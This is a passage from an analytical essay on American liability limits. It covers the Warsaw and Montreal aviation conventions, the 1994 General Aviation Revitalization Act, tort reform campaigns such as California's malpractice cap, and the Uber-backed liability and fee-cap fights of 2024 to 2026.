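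Six months later a Soviet military aircraft destroyed a Korean Air Lines passenger jet over the Sea of Japan. The families' lawyers tried to get around the $75,000 ceiling by arguing that the airline had printed the warning about it on its tickets in 8-point type instead of the 10-point type required by the 1966 agreement. Robinson rejected the argument, although he wrote that the United States would probably never be satisfied with any limit. But *Carriage by Air in the U.S. Court of Appeals*, in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, describes American courts as largely willing to find ways around the ceiling.

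The Foreign Relations Committee approved the protocols again in 1990 and 1991, but the full Senate did not vote. The delay also held up new cargo rules, which nobody opposed, because the Senate treated them as part of the same package. American companies estimated that the outdated paperwork cost them nearly $1 billion a year.

The airlines then abandoned the ceiling themselves. Their international association endorsed a waiver in October 1995, and the US Department of Transportation approved it in January 1997. By June 1998, 105 airlines had signed. They did not need a new treaty, because the Warsaw Convention let an airline and its passenger agree to a higher limit by contract. The committee attributed the waiver to governments' failure to act, while *The Death of the Warsaw System* (2000) treats the lawsuits over the Lockerbie bombing as the turning point. Cheap insurance probably helped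 too, since the ceiling saved the airlines little per ticket.

The Montreal Convention of 1999, which the United States ratified in 2003, wrote a similar rule into a treaty. Up to a threshold, the airline pays for a death or injury regardless of fault. Above it, liability has no ceiling, but the airline can avoid paying more by proving it was not negligent. The threshold began at 100,000 Special Drawing Rights, a unit based on several major currencies, which was worth about $135,000 in 2003. Governments review the threshold for inflation every five years, so its value no longer erodes unnoticed as the Warsaw limit's did.

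### Why small planes became so expensive

While airline passengers were gaining the right to sue for more, small-plane owners were preparing to give up some of their own right to sue. General aviation covers all civil flying outside the airlines, including business jet flights, crop dusting, flight training and weekend trips. According to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), American factories shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. A study for the manufacturers' association put the industry's spending on claims and legal defense at $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986.

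Small planes last for decades, and their makers could be sued over any plane they had ever built. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) describes a review by one maker, Beech, of 203 crashes that federal investigators had examined over four years. The investigators attributed none of them to a design or manufacturing defect. Beech won most of the resulting cases but spent an average of $530,000 defending each one.

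Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on claims about old planes. It can recover the money by adding $10,000 to the price of each new plane if it sells 10,000, but if it sells only 1,000 it has to add $100,000, which drives away more buyers. In 1987 the three main makers said that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built. Cessna, the largest of the three, had stopped making piston-engine planes the year before, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

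But a company has to pay claims over its old planes whether or not it builds new ones. Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits during the eight years when it made no piston planes. Relief from old claims therefore doesn't automatically give a company a reason to resume production, because it also has to expect a profit on the next plane.

### What the pilots gave up

Aircraft makers first asked Congress for a broad liability bill in 1986, but it did not pass. They later asked only for a time limit, arguing that a serious defect would come to light within a certain number of years and that the maker should not be liable for the plane after that. The proposed limit grew from 12 years to 15 and then 18. Ed Bolen, who worked on the bill for Senator Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas, describes the last increase in AIN's *Remembering GARA 30 Years Later* (2024). Senator Howard Metzenbaum of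 Ohio said "I'm coming down from infinity" when the bill's supporters complained that they had already moved from 12 years to 15.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 applies the 18-year limit to planes with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying a scheduled passenger service. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. There are four exceptions:

- the maker knowingly misled federal safety regulators or concealed required information from them
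- the victim was on board for emergency medical treatment
- the victim was not on the plane
- the maker had given a written warranty lasting longer than 18 years

The first exception has mattered in court. A Bell helicopter built in 1976 crashed in 1998, killing four people, after part of its tail rotor failed. When Bell asked regulators to extend the time between maintenance checks, it had not told them about at least five military crashes involving the same part. A California court let the victims' suit go ahead.

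Rodriguez explains the exceptions for people on the ground and medical passengers by saying that pilots had agreed to give up their rights and these people had not. This doesn't account for a pilot's child or friend in the back seat, who lost the right to sue but had probably never heard of the bill. Clinton (1994), in *Statement on Signing the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, praised the law for "preserving the legal rights of passengers and pilots", but he ignored most people who fly in old planes.

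### How pilots got the bill through Congress

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) represented about 60 percent of general aviation pilots. In *Landing liability reform*, written in the spring of 1994, AOPA president Phil Boyer told members that his family's 1977 Cessna had failed to start during a recent outing. He suspected a starter part and worried that the repair shop would have trouble finding one because Cessna no longer built planes that used it.

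Boyer's plane was 17 years old, and the bill he supported would soon end his family's right to sue Cessna over a defect in it. He knew that members were being asked to make the same trade. In the association's surveys, 92 percent of members supported a limit of 15 to 20 years. Pilots also hoped for cheaper planes and newer technology. The parts maker Unison had shelved an electronic ignition system because it feared that lawyers would use the improvement to attack its older product.

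Four days before the Senate vote, AOPA began telephoning members in the states of 21 undecided senators. Callers asked members whether they supported the bill and, if so, immediately connected them to their senator's office. Each office received almost 90 calls, and the total was under 1,900. Of the 21 senators, 20 voted yes, and the bill passed 91 to 8. The calls can't explain all of that margin, since 51 senators were already cosponsors and several were pilots.

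Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the bill. They said Beech and Cessna were together earning about $100 million a year and had chosen to concentrate on profitable business jets. They doubted that modest insurance savings would lower prices much, and warned that crash victims would bear the cost. The trial lawyers' association also organized its own letter-writing campaign.

In the House, the bill stalled in the Judiciary Committee under Jack Brooks of Texas, a Democrat close to the trial lawyers. Dan Glickman, a Democrat whose Kansas district included Wichita, the center of small-plane manufacturing, announced that he would file a discharge petition, which takes a bill away from a committee if 218 members sign. A recent rule change had made the signatures public, so pilots could see who had not signed. *Glickman Says He Will File Discharge Petition to Get Aviation Bill* (1994), from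 his office, counted 302 cosponsors, far more than he needed, but many of them hesitated to defy a chairman. Glickman remembers reaching 216 signatures and telling Brooks that he would get the last two, after which Brooks let the bill go.

The machinists' union helped Democrats vote against their usual allies, the trial lawyers. Its representative, John Goglia, pounded the table at a committee hearing and said his members wanted the jobs. The union still opposed broad limits on lawsuits and accepted this one because it was narrow. Cessna's chairman, Russ Meyer, promised to restart production if the bill passed. Gerald Baliles, a former Democratic governor of Virginia, took that promise to President Clinton, who signed the bill on August 17, 1994.

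### Production and safety afterward

Cessna kept its promise and opened a new factory in Independence, Kansas, in 1996. Piper came out of bankruptcy. Total shipments tripled from 928 in 1994 to 2,816 in 2000, and shipments of piston planes rose nearly fourfold. Total shipments reached 4,070 in 2023, according to trade association figures reported by AIN, still less than a quarter of the 1978 total.

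GAO found that the average price of a new piston aircraft rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, a 25 percent increase after inflation, partly because manufacturers were selling more advanced models. Rodriguez reports that manufacturers' insurance premiums stabilized, but premiums tripled for some repair shops and businesses that trained pilots or rented out planes, after plaintiffs' lawyers who could no longer sue the manufacturer turned to these businesses instead.

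The law helped makers much more with old planes than with new ones. Suppose a plane flies for 40 years, its expected claims cost the maker the same amount each year, and the maker discounts future costs at 7 percent a year. Ending claims after 18 years would then cut the expected cost of claims on a new plane by only about a quarter. For a plane that is already 20 years old, the same rule would remove nearly all the remaining cost. About 65 percent of general aviation aircraft passed out of their makers' liability as soon as the act took effect, according to *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok 2008). The manufacturers would have kept this benefit even if they had never built another plane, so supporters had good reason to want Cessna's promise first.

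The evidence gives little support to the critics' fear that safety would suffer, though it doesn't settle every part of the question. Accidents fell from about 10 per 100,000 flight hours in 1982 to about 7 in 1998, but the decline had started long before the law. Helland and Tabarrok got a cleaner comparison by looking at accidents when planes turned 18. A maker cannot change the design of a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in accidents at that age probably comes from owners and pilots. They studied a sample of 20,000 aircraft, allowing for differences between models and the effects of age.

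Aircraft that had passed the cutoff were about 13.6 percent less likely to have an accident, according to the published estimate reported in Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). People flew these planes less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Helland and Tabarrok attribute this to owners taking more care when they cannot sue the maker. Some of the reduction comes from flying less, which is a loss to people who like to fly. The method also can't show whether makers will design new planes less carefully because their liability now has an end date.

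Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that the old system made flying more dangerous. They estimate that liability costs kept people in older planes, and that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Their conclusion depends on how much of the fall in sales liability caused.

### Were pilots really different from passengers?

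Other causes also contributed to the fall in sales. The country had recessions in 1980, 1981–82 and 1990–91, Congress repealed a tax credit that had helped businesses buy planes, and the factories of the 1970s had left owners with thousands of used aircraft that could fly for 30 years or more. Interest in flying had also declined. After 1994, a strong economy helped the recovery, as did programs that let companies buy shares in a business jet. GAO's panel of experts still rated the 1994 act as the biggest reason for the rebound in manufacturing. The rise in piston planes supports their view, because the jet programs can't explain it and the number of private pilots was still falling until 1998.

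These other causes matter for judging whether the law was needed, but they don't explain why pilots wanted it. A recession could leave an owner unable to afford a new plane, but it wouldn't make the owner willing to give up the right to sue over an old one. Pilots had to believe that liability was the problem, and manufacturers had spent years telling them it was.

Party control predicts the wrong results. A limit on airline lawsuits failed in 1983, when Republicans held the Senate and the White House, and a limit on lawsuits against manufacturers passed in 1994, when Democrats held Congress and the presidency. ProPublica's *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1993* lists 135 Democrats and 170 Republicans among the House bill's cosponsors. Party still mattered, since a Democratic chairman blocked the bill for years and Republicans supported it more uniformly.

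The voting rules explain more of the difference in outcomes. The 1983 protocols won a majority in the Senate but not the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty, so they would have passed under the rules for an ordinary bill. The pilots' bill, however, won by enough votes to pass under either rule.

Organization also helped the pilots. AOPA could send an alert to more than 325,000 members, while airline passengers had no comparable group and relied on lawyers, bereaved families and a few consumer organizations. But organization explains only how effectively pilots pressed their view, not why they sought a limit on liability. AOPA could have defended its members' right to sue, as the railroad brotherhoods did for theirs.

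John Yodice, AOPA's lawyer, rejected the suggestion that pilots did not see themselves as victims. "We are the victims," he told a 1997 panel, explaining that a small plane usually carries the pilot's own family and friends. He said pilots wanted fair compensation but also reasonably priced planes. Pilots could easily picture being hurt but still asked for a liability limit. This is a problem for the simplest version of identification, in which such people oppose limits.

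A rough calculation suggests why pilots sought a limit on lawsuits. The House committee cited federal data attributing only 1 percent of general aviation accidents to defects in design or manufacture. With 1,989 accidents in 1998 and about 219,000 aircraft, that is about one such accident a year for every 11,000 planes. If the right to sue were worth $1 million in each such accident, it would be worth about $90 a year to the average owner. That is little to give up for someone who believes lawsuits add $70,000 or more to the cost of a new plane or make parts hard to find. The 1 percent figure may be too low, because investigators can miss defects, and a family that needs to sue and cannot loses far more than $90.

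Airline passengers were offered a much worse trade than pilots. In 1983 they were already paying only pennies for their airlines' insurance, so the limit would not have saved them a noticeable amount. Nobody seriously expected flights to stop without it, so the passengers' advocates could talk about victims without having to answer for a closed factory or a canceled route. Pilots and passengers may therefore have been more alike than the two laws suggest, and might have changed sides if each had been offered the other's trade. The evidence can't fully separate the effect of how people saw themselves from the effect of what they stood to gain.

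### The September 11 ceiling

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, airline passengers did face losing their flights. Less than two weeks after the attacks, Congress passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which gave the airlines grants and loan guarantees. The act also capped what the two airlines whose planes were hijacked could owe for the attacks at the amount of their liability insurance. Like the Amtrak ceiling, the cap was part of a rescue that Congress wanted for other reasons.

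But the law also created a Victim Compensation Fund, which paid the injured and the families of the dead from the federal Treasury without requiring proof that anyone had been careless. Congress did not cap the fund's total, so one family's award did not reduce another's, unlike after the Chatsworth train crash. In return, applicants gave up the right to sue the airlines, and most eligible families accepted.

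Without the fund, the ceiling would have left thousands of families competing for a fixed amount of insurance money, which Congress probably would not have accepted while the country was in mourning. The fund let members protect both the airlines and the bereaved in the same vote. Taxpayers paid for it, but each taxpayer's share was too small to provoke much opposition.

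## Tort reform campaigns, with doctors and small businesses as the public face

Tort reform, the wider movement to restrict injury lawsuits, has usually asked the public to give up a right so that someone else's insurance will cost less. Pilots, by contrast, gave up lawsuits over planes they owned and flew themselves. Tort reform campaigns tend to follow the same pattern. Liability insurance suddenly becomes expensive or hard to buy. Organizers then put forward a defendant the public likes, often a doctor or a small business, and circulate stories of excessive lawsuits. A bill or ballot measure follows, and after it passes, an injured person asks a court to strike it down.

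### California's doctors in 1975

In the spring of 1975, a California malpractice insurer announced premium increases of up to 400 percent, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Doctors could pay, move away, practice without insurance or quit. Anesthesiologists in San Francisco who could not get coverage went on strike for a month, according to a *Philadelphia Inquirer* article on Consumer Watchdog's site. On May 13, more than 800 doctors, nurses and hospital workers rallied at the Capitol to call for a special session of the legislature. Doctors' spouses camped out at Governor Jerry Brown's office. CalMatters' *Peace treaty ends long war over medical malpractice* (2022) describes this as one of the oddest of the "sleep-ins" that were then common there.

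The campaign drew on sympathy for doctors and on the public's own stake in the crisis, since even Californians who would never be sued for malpractice might need an anesthesiologist. A front-page headline that May, reprinted in Synapse's *May 8, 1975* (2015), warned that the crisis threatened hospital jobs. Barry Keene, the assemblyman who wrote the eventual law, spoke of a "catastrophe of immense proportions to the health care consumer", as quoted in a Berkeley Research Group (2014) report favorable to the law.

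The legislature passed the Medical Injury Compensation Reform Act that September. It capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000 and limited lawyers' fees, but did not cap awards for lost wages or medical care. Liberal Democrats led the effort. A participant interviewed in the UC Davis Business Law Journal remembers that a legislative committee had already predicted the crisis, and that most of the governor's proposals came from its recommendations. The jump in premiums gave legislators a reason to act on them quickly. Afterward, legislators set up a joint committee to study other areas of liability.

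### Why premiums can jump when lawsuits do not

A malpractice insurer collects premiums now and pays most claims years later, investing the money in between. Suppose it expects to pay $10,000 per doctor in five years. If it earns 10 percent a year, it needs $6,209 today. If interest rates fall to 4 percent, it needs $8,219, or 32 percent more, even though the number of lawsuits hasn't increased. Competition makes premiums swing more, because insurers underprice policies in good years and raise prices together when losses build up.

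GAO reported in 2003 that losses on malpractice claims were the main cause of rising premiums over the long run, though investment income and competition also affected premiums. A doctor whose bill doubles in a year can't tell which of these causes is responsible, so a tort reform campaign can blame lawsuits.

In the mid-1980s cities, day-care centers and small manufacturers struggled to get liability insurance, as California's doctors had. A *Time* cover in March 1986 read "Sorry, America, Your Insurance Has Been Canceled". That year an association of engineering firms founded the American Tort Reform Association, and the American Medical Association soon joined. Within the next few years most states restricted injury lawsuits in some way. Nineteen states later took part in a lawsuit accusing insurers of conspiring to cut back coverage, so some governments doubted that lawsuits had caused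 the shortage.

In June 1986, California voters approved Proposition 51 with 62 percent of the vote. It kept joint and several liability for financial losses but made each defendant pay only its own share of pain and suffering. In the earlier example of the bankrupt startup and the rich company that was 10 percent at fault, suppose $4 million of the $10 million award is for pain and suffering. The rich company would owe all $6 million of the financial losses but only $400,000 for pain and suffering, instead of the whole award. Supporters talked mostly about cities and counties that had used taxpayers' money to pay for accidents they had barely caused.

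Larger companies gained from the same rules without appearing in the advertisements. *The CALA Files* (2000), by Carl Deal and Joanne Doroshow, uses documents from tobacco litigation to show that cigarette companies quietly helped fund the movement, including local groups with names like Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse.

### How the coffee case became a joke

The best-known story about excessive lawsuits is the McDonald's coffee case. William Haltom and Michael McCann's *Distorting the Law* (2004) traces how newspapers and campaigners told it. Stella Liebeck, 79, spilled the coffee in her lap in Albuquerque. She suffered third-degree burns, spent eight days in the hospital and needed skin grafts. She first asked McDonald's for about $20,000, and it offered $800. Her lawyers showed at trial that the company had received about 700 burn complaints over ten years. The jury put 20 percent of the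 fault on her.

Most people heard a much shorter story, in which a woman spilled coffee on herself and won millions. Haltom and McCann found that news coverage tended to drop her injuries, the earlier complaints and often the judge's large cut to the award. They thought this version spread because reporters wanted brief, dramatic stories about one person's choices, the kind reform groups told, and not simply because business groups had planted it. The trial lawyers' answer depended on serving temperatures and complaint records, and few people heard it.

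Many people sided against Liebeck, although anyone can spill coffee and they might have been expected to identify with her. Perhaps they told themselves that they would never have sued, much as people escape the fear of being a victim by finding fault with one. This reaction also let reformers, who could not make a giant corporation like McDonald's sympathetic, use the case by making the plaintiff look ridiculous.

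### What voters did

Enough of these campaigns reached the ballot to show whether voters accepted the argument. All the measures below would have restricted lawsuits or lawyers' fees, except the last, which would have raised California's malpractice cap.

| Measure | What it proposed | Yes vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, June 1986 | Several liability for pain and suffering | 62% |
| California, 1988 | Limit on contingency fees | 47% |
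| California, 1996 | Limit on contingency fees | 49% |
| Texas, 2003 | Let the legislature cap non-economic damages | 51% |
| Florida, 2004 | Limit on malpractice lawyers' fees | 64% |
| Nevada, 2004 | Tighter malpractice cap and fee limits | 59% |
| Oregon, 2004 | $500,000 malpractice cap | 49% |
| California, 2014 | Raise the 1975 cap for inflation, test doctors for drugs | 33% |

The Florida measure limited contingency fees, the share of an award that a lawyer collects only if the client wins. It was presented to voters mainly as a guarantee that injured patients would keep at least 70 percent of the first $250,000 and 90 percent of the rest. Trial lawyers put two measures of their own on the same ballot. One, which opened hospitals' records of medical errors to patients, passed with 81 percent of the vote. The other, which took away the license of any doctor with three malpractice judgments,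 passed with 71 percent. Florida voters evidently backed whatever seemed to help patients, rather than siding with doctors or lawyers. The fee limit had little effect because in 2006 the state's supreme court approved a rule that let clients waive it.

The Texas campaign also said that patients were losing their doctors. It needed a constitutional amendment because in 1988 the state's supreme court had ruled against an earlier cap. The vote took place on a Saturday in September, and opponents accused the legislature of choosing a date when few people would turn out. The amendment passed by about two points, which is weak evidence of public demand in a low-turnout election.

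California's 2014 vote fits least well with the idea that sympathy for victims decides these fights. The measure's leading advocate was Bob Pack, whose two children had been killed by a driver abusing prescription drugs. It would have raised the cap to about $1.1 million, roughly restoring the value lost to inflation. Voters rejected it two to one. Doctors, hospitals and insurers outspent its supporters several times over, and warned that a higher cap would raise health costs and drive doctors out. Consumer groups and trial lawyers had added drug testing of doctors partly because it polled well, which made the measure look like a trick. The spending gap, the muddled proposal and voters' habit of rejecting change could each explain the defeat, so it is impossible to say how much identification with doctors contributed.

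### Courts and constitutions

Courts can overturn a liability cap after it becomes law. California's Supreme Court upheld the state's 1975 malpractice cap in 1985 by four votes to three, but courts struck down malpractice caps in Illinois and Georgia in 2010 and in Florida in 2014 and 2017.

The legal dispute is mostly about juries. Opponents of damage caps say that a constitutional right to a jury trial includes the right to receive what the jury awards, so a cap overrides the jury's decision. Defenders answer that the jury still decides how badly someone was hurt, while the legislature has always decided the legal remedy. Some courts have instead struck down caps on equal-treatment grounds, since a cap takes the most from the people with the worst injuries. Because each state court interprets its own constitution, courts in different states have reached opposite rulings on identical laws.

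Legislators can sometimes restore a damages cap after a court strikes it down. Missouri's Supreme Court struck one down in 2012, reasoning that people could bring malpractice claims before juries when the state adopted its constitution. The legislature then abolished the old claim and created a new one by statute, with a cap, and the court upheld the new cap in 2021.

The constitutions of Arizona, Arkansas, Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Wyoming forbid limits on injury damages. Campaigners seeking limits in those states would have to amend the constitution first or turn to Congress, which the state bans do not bind.

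### Did caps keep their promises?

Caps cut awards. RAND studied California malpractice trials that plaintiffs won and estimated in 2004 that the state's 1975 law had reduced what defendants owed by 30 percent. Because the law also limited fees, lawyers lost 60 percent of their income from these cases, while their clients' net recoveries fell by only 15 percent. RAND could not count the injured people who never found a lawyer and so recovered nothing.

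The evidence on premiums is harder to interpret. Kenneth Thorpe estimated in 2004 that malpractice premiums were about 17 percent lower in states that capped awards. Supporters of the California law pointed out that specialists in Los Angeles paid about half as much as those in Philadelphia, but the two cities differ in many ways besides their caps. Consumer Watchdog testified against the law, saying that the state's malpractice premiums rose 450 percent in the 13 years after the cap and fell 2 percent in the 13 years after Proposition 103 began regulating insurers' rates. The 450 percent figure measures total premiums, which grew partly because more doctors bought insurance. General prices also more than doubled over those years, so after inflation, total premiums rose to about two and a half times their starting level.

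Legislatures pass caps when premiums are at their worst. Premiums would often have leveled off anyway as the insurance market recovered, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes caps look more effective than they are. Kathryn Zeiler and Lorian Hardcastle reviewed the research in 2013 and judged it too weak and inconsistent to show that caps lower premiums.

Studies of whether caps keep doctors in practice have found small effects or none. Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2005) found that the number of doctors grew about 3 percent more in states that had adopted caps and similar limits. David Matsa (2007) found no effect for the average resident but 10 to 12 percent more specialists in the most rural areas. In Texas, where campaigners had claimed that doctors were leaving, David Hyman and colleagues (2015) found that the supply had not shrunk before the cap and did not grow measurably faster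 after it. The claim that moved voters, that caps would keep doctors in practice, was therefore the least well supported, except perhaps for people who live far from a specialist.

### The 2022 settlement in California

The $250,000 cap set in 1975 would have been about $1.36 million by 2022 if it had kept up with inflation. Consumer advocates and the trial lawyer Nicholas Rowley had put a measure on that November's ballot to raise the cap for inflation and let juries exceed it in the worst cases. Doctors faced an expensive campaign that they might lose, and the lawyers knew that voters had rejected a measure to raise the cap in 2014. The Consumer Attorneys of California and the state medical association agreed on a bill instead.

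In January 2023 the cap rose to $350,000, or $500,000 when the patient died. In 2026 the limits are $470,000 and $650,000. They increase every year until they reach $750,000 and $1 million in 2033, and then rise by 2 percent a year. A patient harmed by both doctors and a hospital can now collect up to the full cap from each.

After inflation, the new starting cap was worth about 26 percent of the 1975 cap. That year, the same lawyers' group accepted a car insurance minimum worth 23 percent of the 1967 minimum. In both fights the lawyers had a strong argument for adjusting the limit for inflation but settled for about a quarter of the adjusted amount, which suggests how much an existing limit protects the people who benefit from it.

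### Shields for single industries

Some industries skipped the general campaign and asked Congress for protection of their own. What the public got in return varied a great deal.

| Law | Protection | What injured people received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Nuclear companies' liability limited to $560 million per accident | $60 million of private insurance and $500 million of federal cover |
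| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, 1986 | Most injury claims must go to a federal program before any lawsuit | A fund that pays without proof of fault, financed by a tax on each dose |
| Section 230, 1996 | Online platforms not liable as publishers of what users post | No fund or insurance |
| Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, 2005 | Gun makers and sellers not liable for most crimes committed with guns | No fund; dealers must supply a safety device with each handgun |

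In 1957 private insurers would not sell a reactor owner more than $60 million of coverage, and equipment makers would not risk their companies on an accident whose cost nobody could estimate. Congress provided the rest of the coverage. Later amendments moved most of the burden to the industry. Every reactor owner must now contribute after a major accident anywhere in the country, and the total available is about $16 billion.

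In the early 1980s, vaccine makers were leaving the market as lawsuits and prices rose, and doctors feared shortages. Parents who believed vaccines had injured their children had formed an organization, so the people likely to lose from liability limits had a voice in the bargaining. The resulting law created a fund that pays families faster than a court would, but capped its payments for pain and suffering and for deaths at $250,000 each. Families may reject the fund's decision and sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot claim that a vaccine's design was defective.

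Neither of the later shields, Section 230 and the gun law, included money for victims. Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court held that an online service that screened its users' posts could be liable for them like a publisher. Its sponsors hoped that services would remove more offensive material if they no longer risked liability for trying. The law also protects ordinary users who pass on someone else's words. The gun law passed the Senate by 65 votes to 31 with the support of millions of organized gun owners who, like the pilots, wanted their manufacturers to stay in business. Unlike the pilots' law, which kept the right to sue for people on the ground, the gun law took that right from shooting victims who had never bought the product.

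When Congress limited liability for internet companies in 1996 and gun companies in 2005, the companies could blame the person who wrote the post or fired the gun. Uber has made the same argument about its drivers. Reactor operators and vaccine makers have no such person to blame. That may be why Congress saw less need for compensation in the 1996 and 2005 laws, though the organized strength of gun owners and the small lobby for victims of internet companies also help explain it.

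### Uber in Nevada

In 2024 a committee backed by Uber collected more than 206,000 signatures for a Nevada measure to cap contingency fees at 20 percent in all civil cases, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. Uber gave the committee $5 million. Supporters said that clients would keep more of their money and "billboard attorneys" would get less, according to The Nevada Independent. Uber Sexual Assault Survivors for Legal Accountability joined trial lawyers in court to stop the measure, arguing that the cap would leave victims of driver misconduct unable to find a lawyer. The American Tort Reform Association, which filed a brief on Uber's side, asserted in its summary, *Uber Sexual Assault Survivors for Legal Accountability* (2024), that Nevadans still supported the cap after hearing the other side's arguments.

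A fee cap limits liability indirectly, by making some cases not worth a lawyer's time. Its effect depends on what the percentage applies to, and the Nevada Supreme Court's *Order of Reversal and Remand* (2025) found that the petition's summary misled voters on this point. Suppose a client settles with Uber for $100,000 after $10,000 in litigation costs and $40,000 in medical bills. Nevada's existing malpractice cap would allow the lawyer up to 35 percent of $90,000, or $31,500. A voter reading the summary would expect 20 percent of $100,000, or $20,000. But the measure left out the usual rule that medical bills cannot be deducted before the fee is calculated. If a court allowed the deduction, the fee would be 20 percent of $50,000, or $10,000. A lawyer who expected to spend $15,000 worth of time on the case would turn it down.

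An Uber-funded committee responded to the January 2025 ruling with billboards about "greedy lawyers". By the end of March, Uber and the trial lawyers had reached a deal, described in The Nevada Independent's *Uber, Nevada trial lawyers strike deal* (2025). Under the deal, which did not address fees, ride-hailing companies would no longer be liable for their drivers' conduct as long as they carried $1 million of insurance for each trip, down from $1.5 million. Victims could still sue Uber for its own failures, such as careless screening. Both sides informally promised not to seek bills or ballot measures against each other for six years. A legislative committee approved the bill unanimously the day after its introduction, and it became law on May 19 (Nevada Legislature, 2025).

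### Riders' fares in California

Uber began its California campaign with the cost to passengers, writing in *Reforming Insurance in California, and the Future of Rideshare in the State* that state-required insurance took about a third of every fare, and nearly half in Los Angeles County. It singled out the $1 million of coverage against underinsured drivers, which no taxi or bus had to carry. In the fall of 2025 the legislature cut this to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident in SB 371. In exchange, Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition to a bill letting their drivers unionize, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill*. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the trade as good for both riders and drivers.

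A passenger with $500,000 of injuries caused by an uninsured driver could once have collected all of it from Uber's insurance, and now collects $60,000 plus whatever their own car insurance pays. There is little evidence so far that fares have fallen. CalMatters (2026) reported that average fares from January to April were about the same as or slightly above those of a year earlier, and that riders paid $4.67 a mile in May, compared with $4.70 the previous May. Fares might have risen more without the law. Uber says riders have saved millions but gave no proof, and it must report the savings to the state by February 2027.

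Legislators also learned late that Uber mostly insures itself. Consumer Watchdog found that a company Uber owns covers almost 95 percent of its risk and that its insurance reserves had doubled in two years to $12.46 billion. Uber called the group's conclusions speculation and said actuaries set the reserves. If the reserves are too large, as the group believes, Uber was charging itself part of the insurance cost included in each fare.

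In October 2025, soon after SB 371 passed, Uber filed a much broader measure for the November 2026 ballot. Supporters called it the Protecting Automobile Accident Victims from Attorney Self-Dealing Act, according to the Daily Journal's *Trial lawyers rally against Uber-backed fee cap initiative* (2026), and some lawyers compared it to the 1975 malpractice law. The measure would have capped lawyers' fees and limited recoverable medical costs for every car crash in the state, whether or not Uber was involved. Tratten (2026), in *CAOC is fighting back against the Uber initiative*, noted that it did not cap the fees of Uber's own lawyers.

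Nora Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who studied no-fault insurance and opposed the measure, said in CalMatters' *Uber ballot initiative sparks showdown with lawyers, doctors* (2026) that voters might still approve it for its "bumper sticker quality". Few people would object to crash victims keeping more of their settlements. Florida's 2004 vote supports her view, but California has twice rejected fee limits. The official title printed for voters would have been less helpful to Uber, because it says the measure "limits automobile accident victims' recovery of medical expenses" as well as their lawyers' fees (California Secretary of State, 2026).

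The trial lawyers qualified their own measure, which would have treated ride-hailing firms as common carriers, like buses and trains, with a higher duty to protect passengers (KPBS's *Rideshare liability measure qualifies for November ballot* (2026)). Their ads drew on reports of sexual assaults in Ubers. CalMatters (2026) reported that each side had raised or set aside more than $75 million when they agreed on a bill, SB 623. The legislature passed it unanimously on June 25, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it hours later, according to the Daily Journal's *Newsom signs rideshare compromise bill, averting costly ballot fight* (2026). Both measures came off the ballot.

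The compromise regulates medical liens but does not cap fees. Under a lien, a doctor treats a crash victim for nothing up front and collects from the settlement. Uber says that lawyers and doctors use liens to inflate bills and win bigger settlements. *California Enacts SB 623, Avoids Ballot Fight on Personal Injury Recovery* (Balestrieri, Rich and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for ride-hailing crashes from January 2027, victims can recover no more for such treatment than the 70th percentile of what local providers bill for it. If a doctor bills $100,000 for an operation and 70 percent of local bills are $60,000 or less, the victim can claim $60,000. Lawyers must also disclose more about their ties to doctors, and Uber must check its drivers' criminal records every year.

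Rowley, who had helped force the malpractice settlement four years earlier, was again among the negotiators. "Now we can stop seeing all the commercials," Assemblymember Blanca Pacheco said at a hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom blesses Uber ballot measure truce*.

### New York and Congress

Uber won its broadest result in New York, where it campaigned on behalf of people who buy car insurance. Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group Uber backs, had spent nearly $9.6 million by late April 2026 on advertising for Governor Hochul's changes to injury law, Bloomberg Government's *Uber’s Lobbying Battle Against Trial Lawyers Snarls NY Budget* (2026) reported. The governor's own coalition included small businesses, police and fire unions, truckers, auto repair shops and district attorneys. New Yorkers paid an average premium of $1,896 in 2023, almost a third above the national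 figure, and insurers still lost money there, Carrier Management (2026) noted. A budget research group estimated that the changes would cut premiums by about 10 percent, or roughly $190 a year for the average driver. That is enough for a voter to notice, unlike the few dollars at stake in most liability limits. More than 80 percent of voters in each party supported the proposals in a poll that the Uber-backed group promoted.

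The trial lawyers answered that injured people would collect less and rates would not fall. They saved joint and several liability, which Hochul had wanted to restrict, and legislators added limits on insurers' profits. But under the new law, anyone more than half at fault for a crash can no longer collect for pain and suffering, and drivers who were breaking certain laws at the time can collect at most $100,000. The first rule also applies to pedestrians, so one who was 55 percent at fault, with $200,000 of pain and suffering, would have collected $90,000 for it before and now gets nothing. Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Signs Insurance Bill That Guts Crash Victims' Rights* (2026) remarked that people in New York City are more likely to be victims of cars than to own them. The campaign had appealed to them mostly as buyers, citing delivery costs and the price of goods that come by truck. Bloomberg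 Government's *Uber, Mamdani, State Workers Win Big in Budget* (2026) listed Uber among the winners and trial lawyers among those who had not done well.

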